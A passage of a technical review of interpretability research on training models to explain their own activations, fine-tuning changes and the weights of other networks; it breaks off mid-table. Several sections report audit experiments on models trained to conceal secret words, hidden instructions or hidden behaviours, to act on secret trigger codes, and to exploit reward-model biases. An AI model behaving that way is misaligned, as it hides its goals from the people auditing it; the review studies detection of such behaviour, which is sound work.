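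The shared weights are mostly evidence of where the network stores its preferences. To choose a flat, the network also has to rescale the attributes, combine them with the weights and compare two totals, or do something else that gives the same choices. The models were never asked about that procedure, and the choices used to score their reports could not have shown whether an answer was right. Checking an answer would require measurements from inside the network.

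## Training models to explain themselves with interpretability results as labels

Plunkett and colleagues could train GPT-4o on correct reports about its preferences because they had estimated those preferences from its choices. To train a model to report on its internal steps, researchers likewise need measurements of those steps, which existing interpretability methods can produce in large numbers.

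Li and colleagues turn such measurements into training examples. They take a question $q$ about a target model $M$, get the answer from an interpretability procedure $T$, and fine-tune an explainer $\mathcal{E}$ to write that answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{E}} = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}(T(M,q) \mid q)\big].$$

This is the usual loss for language models, with the procedure's answer as the text to predict. The loss on a question is 0.69 if the explainer gives the answer a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives the answer a probability of 0.9.

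### Features, patches and hints

The first kind of label describes a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions chosen from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and the more a token's activation points along it, the more active the feature is on that token. An automated method collects texts on which the feature is active and has a language model describe them. For example, if a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Li and colleagues took their descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features from Neuronpedia, a public database.

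The explainer has to receive the feature as a vector because the feature can't be written as text. In a prompt such as "What does this mean at layer 12?", Li and colleagues skip the embedding lookup at one position and insert the feature's vector there, so the explainer processes it as if it were a word. If the target model's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the explainer's, a matrix trained along with the explainer converts the feature's vector to the explainer's size.

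The second kind of label records the result of activation patching. The researchers give the target the text "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers, then replace its activation at one token, across a block of layers, with one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the text, the location and the new vector. It must predict whether the target's answer changes and what the answer will be.

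For the third kind, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer must predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and what that answer would be. In both of these tasks, the researchers balanced the examples so that the answer changed about half the time.

### Results for self-explanation

The main experiment trained five models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's features. A language model judged how closely each description of a held-out feature matched the Neuronpedia label. The trained models also described two kinds of vectors not included in their training, whole activations and differences between two activations. These have no labels, so a simulator model used each description to predict where the vector would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, multiplied by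 100.

| Explainer | Held-out features (judge) | Whole activations (simulator) | Activation differences (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
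| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Training clearly helped with held-out features. It helped much less with whole activations, where the untrained model already scored 43.3.

The copy got a judge score of 76.2 after training on all the available features. When Li and colleagues trained on only 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8 per cent of the data, it reached 71 per cent of that score, or about 54. This is slightly below the 58.5 that the nearest-neighbour method gets from the full data, but on the simulator scores the small training set was enough to beat that method. Self-explanation therefore does roughly as well as the nearest-neighbour baseline with about a hundredth of the data.

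On the other two tasks, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each served as both target and explainer. An answer counted only if both parts were right.

| Task | Target | Explained by its own copy | Explained by the other model | Its own copy, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
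| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

A copy of each target model explains it better than other models do, so the advantage can't come from one model being the better explainer overall. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6 per cent of the time, but its answer changed in about half the cases.

### Self-knowledge or similar representations?

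The first table suggests a simpler explanation for these results than privileged access. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have different weights from the target, yet they describe its held-out features as well as a copy of the target does. Any skill they share with the copy can't depend on knowing the target's exact weights.

These related models do represent text in similar ways. Li and colleagues compared each explainer's activations with the target's on the same text. By one measure, the similarity was 97 per cent for Llama-3-8B, 85 per cent for the Instruct model and 0.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Explainers with more similar activations generally gave better descriptions.

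The 70-billion-parameter model provides a more direct test, because the researchers changed the similarity without changing the model. Before teaching it to explain anything, they trained the conversion matrix to map the target's activations onto the larger model's. This closed more than four fifths of the gap to the target's copy on held-out features, and just over half on whole activations. A better conversion might close more of the gap, since the aligned activations were only 21 per cent similar to the target's.

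In another experiment, the target was the base version of Gemma-2-9B. A copy of the target scored 43.5 at explaining it, while a related instruction-tuned model scored 57.1, so general skill at following instructions can matter more than having an explainer identical to the target.

The explainers also seem to translate directions into words regardless of how a particular layer uses them. When Li and colleagues removed the layer number from the prompt, 77 per cent of the tokens in the descriptions stayed the same, and when they gave a wrong layer number, 75 per cent did. Which texts activate a feature also depends on the target's earlier layers, which are not part of the explainer's input. If someone changed those layers so that fruit activated the "city names" direction, the explainer would receive the same vector and presumably still output "city names".

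The patching and hint results probably come from self-simulation instead. In the hint task, the second part of the correct response is always the target's answer to the question without the hint. A copy of the target can find this by answering the question itself, and it can predict the hint's effect by answering again with the hint included. An outsider could do just as well by querying the target twice. In the patching task, a version of Qwen3-8B trained without seeing the patched vector scored 59.9 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for the version that saw it. This was still better than Llama's score with the vector, so most of the copy's advantage in this task can't come from reading the patched activation.

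Li and colleagues have shown that a copy of the target model is a convenient and data-efficient explainer. Their results don't show that the copy has any information about its own mechanism that a different model with well-aligned representations couldn't learn.

### Training models to name what influenced them

Related work tries to make models give the real reasons for their answers. Researchers get the labels by changing the input and observing the effect on the answer, so they don't need access to the activations.

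Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built their labels from single influential words. For an input $x$ that the model classifies as $\hat{y}$, the influence of a word $w$ is

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w}),$$

where $x_{-w}$ is the same text with the word blanked out. If blanking out "hate" in "I hate waking up early" lowers the probability of "negative" more than blanking out any other word, the correct explanation is "hate". They used three styles of explanation. The model could list the word, blank it out in the sentence, or replace it to reverse the classification, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation passed the test if making the corresponding edit changed the model's answer.

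They trained two Tulu-2 models on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples of the models' original training data. On sentiment analysis, the share of listed words that passed rose from 12 to 30 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 14 to 25.5 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. Training on the correct classifications instead left both figures almost unchanged. Faithfulness fell in a few of the 18 combinations of model, task and style.

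Most explanations still failed the test, as did most of the labels. In a sample of the sentiment training data, blanking out the most influential word changed the answer only 34 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. Often no single word decides the answer, and a one-word explanation can't express that.

Transfer between tasks depended on the style of explanation. A model trained to list influential words in sentiment analysis also improved on two other tasks, by 7 and 4 percentage points, but the other two styles didn't transfer reliably. Training also transferred somewhat between styles, and a model trained to list influential words could often make better edits too.

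These labels come from the model before training, and training may change which words influence its answers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this makes fixed labels unsuitable and that reinforcement learning is a better fit because it rewards a model for its own outputs. They insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say why. Suppose it answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is inserted. Its explanation should then mention "secretly". The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

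They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on inserted random words and, separately, on inserted biased hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation rose from near zero in the base models to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on random words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 on hints. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would score zero, because half the insertions in the data were influential.

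For comparison, they used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned this about as well as they did with reinforcement learning. The reported scores for hints are identical to three decimal places under both methods, so one pair may be a copying error. But when the supervised models explained their answers, they still left out the influential words.

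The skill learned through reinforcement learning carried over to new datasets, with correlations of up to 0.69, but hardly at all to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words scored 0.18 on hints, but training it on hints did not carry over to random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

However, the experiment doesn't track how the model's decisions change during training, though the argument requires this. Cheah and colleagues used the untrained model to identify which insertions were influential, and kept those labels throughout. Suppose that, after some training, the model answers "to take credit" with or without "secretly". The reward would still favour explanations that mention the word, although it no longer affects the answer. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If they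 use the original's, they don't show that the trained model's explanations are faithful to its own behaviour. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can become outdated and propose recomputing them at each step.

### Answering questions about activations

Labels are easier to get from the text that produced an activation than from an intervention. If researchers record activations while a model processes a film review, they already know whether the review is positive and which words come next. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples of this kind to train models to answer questions about activations. Some questions were about the instructions a model had received, some required a yes-or-no classification, and the rest were about the words before or after those whose activations were recorded.

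An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and then a question. After the second layer, the researchers add a recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there.

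Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that withheld information. In one test, 20 models had each been trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions in the prompt, it scored 59 per cent against 52. The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

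One concern is text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that, as anyone who could read the text could do. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this with models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt gave only a person's name, so the text couldn't reveal facts such as a favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent without training, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35 per cent of the time. The open models themselves could answer over 80 per cent of such questions when asked directly.

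In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) classed 49.4 per cent of the oracle responses in one test as generic. A typical response was that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which could be said of most mathematics problems. More specific responses were often invented. When a model was working on circular arrangements of objects, the oracle also described the letters in BANANA, which were unrelated to the problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that an oracle can sometimes answer from its own knowledge because it is a capable language model.

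Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems with better training questions. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations on that text. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still hallucinated often, but repeated sampling helped identify unreliable answers. On the secret-word task, accuracy was 46.6 per cent without filtering. It was 94.3 per cent when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in only 19.4 per cent of cases.

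An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that were further fine-tuned on a particular concept. A forum post on these experiments reports that the oracles often failed to name that concept, and were usually confident in their wrong answers. An ordinary oracle could still find the concept, and it was still detectable inside the failing one. Training that gives a model something to report may therefore also damage its ability to report it, which is a risk for self-explanation.

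Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do without labels in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first model earns more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers could also test a description by editing it. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to Claude's activations. Claude then used the new ending about half the time.

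The only labels this method can inherit errors from are the text summaries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to start the training. But it rewards descriptions that are useful to the second model, even if they are false. For instance, the descriptions sometimes name a specific king when the text mentions only the dynasty. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce such inventions by training on preferences between descriptions. It measures success largely by how well the descriptions recover the source text, so text inversion would count as success.

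### Describing what fine-tuning changed

All the activation methods describe a model's state on particular inputs. A description of a change to the weights comes closer to an algorithm. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of a fine-tuned model as

$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \tau_i,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\tau_i$ is the change. The aim is to train one adapter that, when added to any of the fine-tuned models, makes it describe its own $\tau_i$.

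In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) got their labels by choosing the answers first. They trained 4,760 models, each to bring up its own topic, such as the NBA, only when a message began with a secret, random three-digit code. They trained an adapter on all but 100 of these models to make them name their topics. They then added the adapter to the remaining 100 and asked, "What topic were you trained on?" For Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. The question was always the same and didn't contain the code, so the answers must have depended on the weights.

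The same adapter scored only 1.25 when describing models trained on news stories, though an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. For each of five base models, the adapter got 0 out of 100 right, no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues suggest that reporting a topic only requires the model to produce a version of the behaviour, while reporting the code requires working backwards from a detector to the input that sets it off.

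This failure matters for programs. Written as code, one of these models might be

```
if message.startswith("Your SEP code is 432"):
    mention("NBA")
```

The adapter can supply the second line but not the first. Most algorithms consist largely of conditions and the steps that depend on them.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviours, and added a second stage of training that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that had also learned not to admit to them. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. Accuracy on new examples of familiar kinds of behaviour also rose with model size, from 37.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion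 parameters to 77.3 per cent for one with 14 billion.

The most informative test used a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's responses during training. The trained model had learned 52 behaviours that did this. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them, up from 2 without it, but in 100 attempts it never reported their shared purpose, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

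The adapter also works less well on behaviour the original model already had. Models reported two hidden behaviours 22 and 26 per cent of the time when Shenoy and colleagues added them after training the adapter, but 8 and 10 per cent of the time when the original model already had them. Most of a language model's abilities, including addition, are already in the original model.

### From parts to a whole program

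These labels give the meaning of a direction, the result of one patch, the influence of a word, or the topic of some fine-tuning, but none of them is an algorithm. A correct collection of such facts would constrain the algorithm, but someone would still have to assemble the algorithm from them. An explainer's errors would also add up. If a program had ten steps and an explainer got each one right 64 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right about 1 per cent of the time.

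Errors in the labels also limit this training. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that the judge had scored 0. About 44 per cent of these failures came from poor labels, and only about 27 per cent were clear mistakes by the explainer. In one case, the label referred to technical terms in computing, but the feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. Training can evidently average out some random errors, but if a labelling method always misses the same kind of mechanism, the explainer has no examples to learn it from.

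Goel and colleagues' approach of choosing the label first suggests an experiment that would avoid both problems. The label would be a whole program, and the researchers would build the model to fit it:

1. Write many short programs in pairs that give the same outputs by different methods. For example, one program could check whether a list is a permutation of 1 to 10 by sorting it, and the other by counting how often each number occurs.
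2. Train each program into a separate copy of a base model, using interventions to make its variables occupy known places, as in *InterpBench*. Discard the copies that fail the intervention tests.
3. Train a single adapter across the remaining copies to write each one's program in reply to a fixed question.
4. Test it on new pairs of programs. Switch the adapter off and intervene on the model to check the program it wrote.

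If the adapter writes the counting program, replacing the model's stored count of 3s with the count from a list with two 3s should change its answer from yes to no. The researchers would have decided in advance where the count is stored, so they wouldn't need a flexible alignment map, which could make almost any program appear to fit. They could also reward the adapter for the share of correct predictions instead of for matching a fixed text, since the same program can be written in many ways.

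The pairs are the most important part of the design because an adapter that recognises only the task would choose the right method just half the time, as would an outsider who could only query the model. To test for privileged access, the researchers would also train another model on the same examples, with aligned activations from the target. If that model did as well as the adapter, the advantage would come from the shared representations.

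None of these projects has trained a model this way. Goel and colleagues' failure with secret codes suggests starting with something easier, such as asking the adapter which of ten known conditions sets off a behaviour. A good result would apply only to algorithms that researchers had put into the model themselves. The next test would be a model that had learned modular addition from examples alone. Researchers could compare the program it writes with the circles and frequencies they find in its weights.

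## Language models that read raw weights

Most of the explainers described so far needed training on labelled examples. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, can read and write the weights of small networks without any such training. The paper calls this weight-space programming. If it works on trained networks, decompilation might not need a special model trained on hundreds of thousands of compiled examples. Replications, benchmarks and criticism followed within weeks. Much of the dispute is about how much of a network Astra had actually read.

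### What Astra read, and with which tools

In the simplest experiment, Takehi and colleagues trained four networks to play versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 by 10 grid. They pasted each network's 17,253 weights into a prompt as plain text and asked Astra which game the network played. Astra couldn't run code or the network, and had to answer in a single reply. It identified all four games, and gave its answer for Breakout with 99 per cent confidence.

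Other experiments allowed much more. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the original post presents two different techniques as one ability. In some experiments Astra works from the raw numbers, and in others it writes Python programs that analyse them. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, went through the released results. For the experiments on reading, the two critics' accounts combine as follows:

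| Task | Weights | Python | Could run the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | about 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Find a text model's language and copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | Correct for all 3 models |
| Pick the flattering one of two language models | 270 million | Yes | No | 0 of 4 |
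| The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | Yes | Yes, for up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |

The result on copying heads, which are attention heads that repeat earlier text, is the best verified. The researchers had measured which heads did this in three small transformers, and Astra identified exactly those heads in all three. It did so by multiplying weight matrices together, a technique that Elhage and colleagues had published and that the prompt didn't mention. This is competent interpretability research, but Astra was looking for a known kind of component with a known method, so it didn't have to state an unfamiliar algorithm.

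The other results are weaker. Astra named the text models' languages correctly in six out of six attempts, but its confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62 with three languages to choose from. It also chose correctly between two language models all three times, but guessing would do that one time in eight.

### What a heatmap already shows

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that naming the games is easier than it sounds. Each network's input has five channels for every cell of the grid, and the prompt labels them with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". The first layer connects each of these 500 inputs to 32 units, so it contains 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. Three lines of Python measure how strongly the layer responds to channel $k$ at row $r$ and column $c$:

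$$s_{r,c,k} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} W_{r,c,k,j}^2}.$$

Plotting these numbers on the grid gives a picture of the game. In Breakout, the agent's channel is strong along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the maze is visible.

The pictures form because an input that is never active during training doesn't affect the loss, so its weights stay near their small starting values. The heatmap therefore shows where each kind of object appeared. It contains nothing about the later layers, which turn those positions into moves.

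In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested how far Astra's reading goes beyond this. The researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute, spent three days on the work, starting the day after the original post appeared. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 out of 12 attempts. Both models fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so they must have used the weights. But shuffling also erases the picture in the first layer, so this control can't show whether the models used anything besides that picture.

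Smaller models can partly interpret raw weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers for Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with one run each. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right 38 per cent of the time over 132 runs, compared with 15 per cent on shuffled weights.

### New games

To separate layout from other factors, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games not in the original experiment. They kept the same grid, channels and prompt, and asked Astra about each network three times.

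| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal is on the bottom row, past moving hazards, and "up" has no effect | The ship fires the hazards |
| Whac-A-Mole, where the "do nothing" action hits a mole | Nine holes in a square, some of them dangerous, and the game's name | The agent has to hit the moles |
| A shooter stuck on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire | In one run of three, that "up" and "down" fire at targets | The firing, in the other two runs, and that missed shots come back round the screen |

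Astra evidently read the layout rather than guessing it. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network with much less training had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. Astra described games better than it named them. It described the asteroid game almost perfectly but called it Frogger all three times.

Some of what Astra missed may not be in the weights. For example, a network can dodge bullets without representing who fired them. But the action a network takes next to a mole is part of the procedure it implements, and Astra got that action wrong. Because the hitting action had the lowest bias, Astra concluded that the agent avoids it.

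The successful run on the shooter shows what better reading of the weights would involve. Astra identified that the agent never leaves its row, even though the weights for "up" and "down" are strong and specialised. It inferred, with 64 per cent confidence, that these actions must do something other than move the agent. It reached that conclusion by combining the first layer with the output layer, which a heatmap of the inputs does not do.

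### A Breakout network turned back into Python

Astra can write networks as well as read them. Takehi and colleagues asked it for a network to play Breakout in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. It returned 20,486 weights in one reply without running anything, and the network scored 517 points. Goworek and colleagues made three attempts, and their networks scored 514, 550 and 307. They suspected that Astra first designs a strategy and then converts it into weights, much as Tracr converts RASP programs. If so, another model should be able to recover the strategy.

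Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, each received the weights and architecture of a network that Astra had written, along with the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python, but were instructed not to run the network, any of its layers or the game. No technical barriers enforced these instructions, though another AI agent later found no breaches.

Both models finished within about six minutes. Their Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. Across 1,000 games, the programs averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network.

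The two models also gave the same explanation of how the network plays. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network connects to the bricks, so they don't affect how it plays.

A language model could write a good Breakout program from general knowledge of the game, without reading any weights, but that program would not be expected to reproduce a particular network's mistakes. The same two models decompiled three other networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and their programs again matched every move in the states tested. The models also succeeded with Astra's network when told nothing about the game, and inferred that the inputs formed a 10 by 10 grid. The programs therefore depended on the networks' weights, as the third standard requires.

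The matching moves establish behavioural equivalence on those states. The main evidence for mechanistic equivalence is that both accounts of the units fit the design Astra described when it wrote the network. A direct test would be to set the four landing units to their values for a different column and check whether the paddle goes to that column.

### Why written networks are easier to read

Written and trained networks look very different, even when they have similar shapes:

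| Network | Weights in use | Typical (median) size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Breakout, written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

The network from the original post has 815 nonzero weights, and only 6 of its 32 first-layer units do anything, so a reader has few connections to follow. Large weights also push a unit fully on or off, so a single `if` statement can replace it. The units that choose the move in Astra's network always behave this way, and the decompiled programs match the network even on impossible boards. Opus 5.5 used weights of only 3 and −3 for its decision units, and exact rules for its network hold only on boards that can occur in a game.

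Most importantly, in a written network the writer chose each unit's job before setting its weights. Units in a trained network rarely correspond to single variables, so the reader has to find the variables before writing a program.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in transformers that another group had written for language tasks. In 21 of them, 99 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and 95 per cent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The paper suggests that a language model first works out a symbolic solution and then writes it as a program in the form of a network.

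Results on a task with no obvious program support this explanation. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without access to any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit achieves 82.0 per cent, and a trained network of the same design achieves 96.7 per cent.

The Breakout result is still an advance on the trained decompilers for Tracr networks, because general-purpose models recovered working programs without examples to learn from or a compiler to standardise the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model whose own Breakout network scored only 14, also decompiled Astra's network perfectly. But the most important similarity between these networks and Tracr's is that a program existed before the weights did. Goworek and colleagues do not report a similar translation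 of a network that learned its game by training.

### Arithmetic and familiar datasets

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested reading weights without tools on networks whose first layer is less revealing. Ahmed trained small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, in a prompt that didn't name the dataset or the classes.

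Claude's calculations were often good. One network had stopped after three training updates, and Claude inferred roughly that number from the network's stored variances. Such networks keep a running variance that starts at 1, and by default each update keeps 90 per cent of the old value. Three updates therefore leave $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of the starting value, and the stored variances were near that figure.

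Claude also correctly identified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as the training data for two networks. It had noticed that the output weights separate four classes from the other six, which fits CIFAR-10's four vehicles and six animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. This changed the order of the outputs but not how the network recognises each class. Claude found the group of four in its new place, but it named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It took the car and truck outputs to be the deer and horse outputs.

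Claude made a similar mistake with an unfamiliar dataset. One network classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, but Claude concluded with 70 per cent confidence that it sorted photographs of animals. Claude had found a feature that responds to dark green and favours one output, and it called that output "frog" when the class was trees. Claude also identified three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks.

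Ahmed concludes that this kind of reading consists of local arithmetic and assumptions from well-known datasets. Claude reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. Self-reports like this are weak evidence, as Claude's account of how it adds numbers shows, but some claims it based on partial tracing also failed when Ahmed checked them. Most configurations were run only once. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may also be impossible for any reader, though a model with Python wouldn't face that limit.

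### Two benchmarks with calculation allowed

In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested Astra on 210 tasks involving small networks and gave it Python to use. Their benchmark, WEBench, covers ten operations, including building, repairing and reading networks. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights, and it could run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything or fit its answer to the network's outputs. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts (83 per cent).

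The results depended strongly on what information determined the correct answer. The table shows how many of the scored attempts passed, both for the whole benchmark and for the three operations that analyse networks without changing them.

| What determines the answer | All tasks | Reading | Diagnosing faults | Verifying claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 40 of 40 | 9 of 9 | 15 of 15 |
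| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 20 of 20 | 99 of 112 | none |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra never saw | 514 of 742 | 65 of 126 | none | 32 of 57 |

In this benchmark, reading a network means returning one of its properties. One task is to find the largest output of a six-layer network whose 12 inputs can each range from −1 to 1, along with input values that produce it. Problems like this are hard in the worst case, but these networks are small and Astra could do calculations.

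Some of Astra's failures in the bottom row may reflect missing information about the data, because the weights determine how a network responds to any given photograph but not which photographs it will receive. Astra could still have done better, since Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a miss as a failure only if they had shown that a permitted method could pass. In five of the task groups with failures, programs of 2 to 30 lines pass most attempts. Astra's mistakes included treating a non-linear network as linear and assuming that networks with similar weights behave alike.

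Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights that came from training, which again suggests that trained networks are harder to read than constructed ones. But 228 of the failures also depended on unseen data, so the benchmark can't cleanly separate the effects of training and unseen data. The overall pass rate also partly reflects the benchmark's design, because the researchers increased task difficulty to find where Astra's success declined. Astra's successor, Astra 6.2, scored much higher on 30 attempts from tasks where Astra had done worst.

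*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) applied stricter rules to ten reading tasks. A model can calculate with the weights but can never run the network, and the software checks for code that runs it indirectly. The tasks include finding heads that copy text in transformers without their embeddings, and identifying what fine-tuning taught a model from the change in its weights. The benchmark rotates or reorders the networks' weights without changing the networks' behaviour, so that a model can't rely on remembered positions.

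GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on reading and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. These are lower bounds, because runs the software flagged as possible cheating count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had reviewed them yet. Scores for repairing networks were lower, at 0.571 and 0.404, although GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks.

In another set of tasks, the language models had to judge whether a requested edit was possible. A small edit may restore a skill that the network has but can't use, but it can't add one the network never learned. The Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly chance, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260. So models that can find a particular component may still be unable to tell from the weights which skills the whole network has.

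### A model given its own weights

In all these cases, the model read another network. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, work on themselves. Each could read and change its own weights in Python, inspect its activations, and run itself up to 20 times to compare an edit with the original. The software blocked all training.

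The work follows an experiment in which Astra edited a much smaller Qwen model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. With Python and 50 runs of the model, Astra raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The edit weakened what certain layers write along one direction, a tool that Fan and colleagues also gave their models. If $W$ is an output matrix and $u$ a direction of length 1, the edited matrix is $W - \alpha uu^{\top}W$. For an input $x$, it gives

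$$(W - \alpha uu^{\top}W)x = Wx - \alpha\,(u^{\top}Wx)\,u.$$

The layer's output moves along $u$ by an amount that depends on how far the output already pointed in that direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, point out that Astra's edit therefore amounts to activation steering, an established method for pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. Astra found the direction by comparing texts with and without repetition, so it did not have to work out how the model computes anything.

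Fan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model two tasks. The first was to improve itself, starting from a report on its own failures. The second was to repair a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one MLP output matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with large random numbers. They told the model only that some values were corrupt.

The 27-billion-parameter model made several claims that the experiments can check:

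| Claim | What it was based on | Whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
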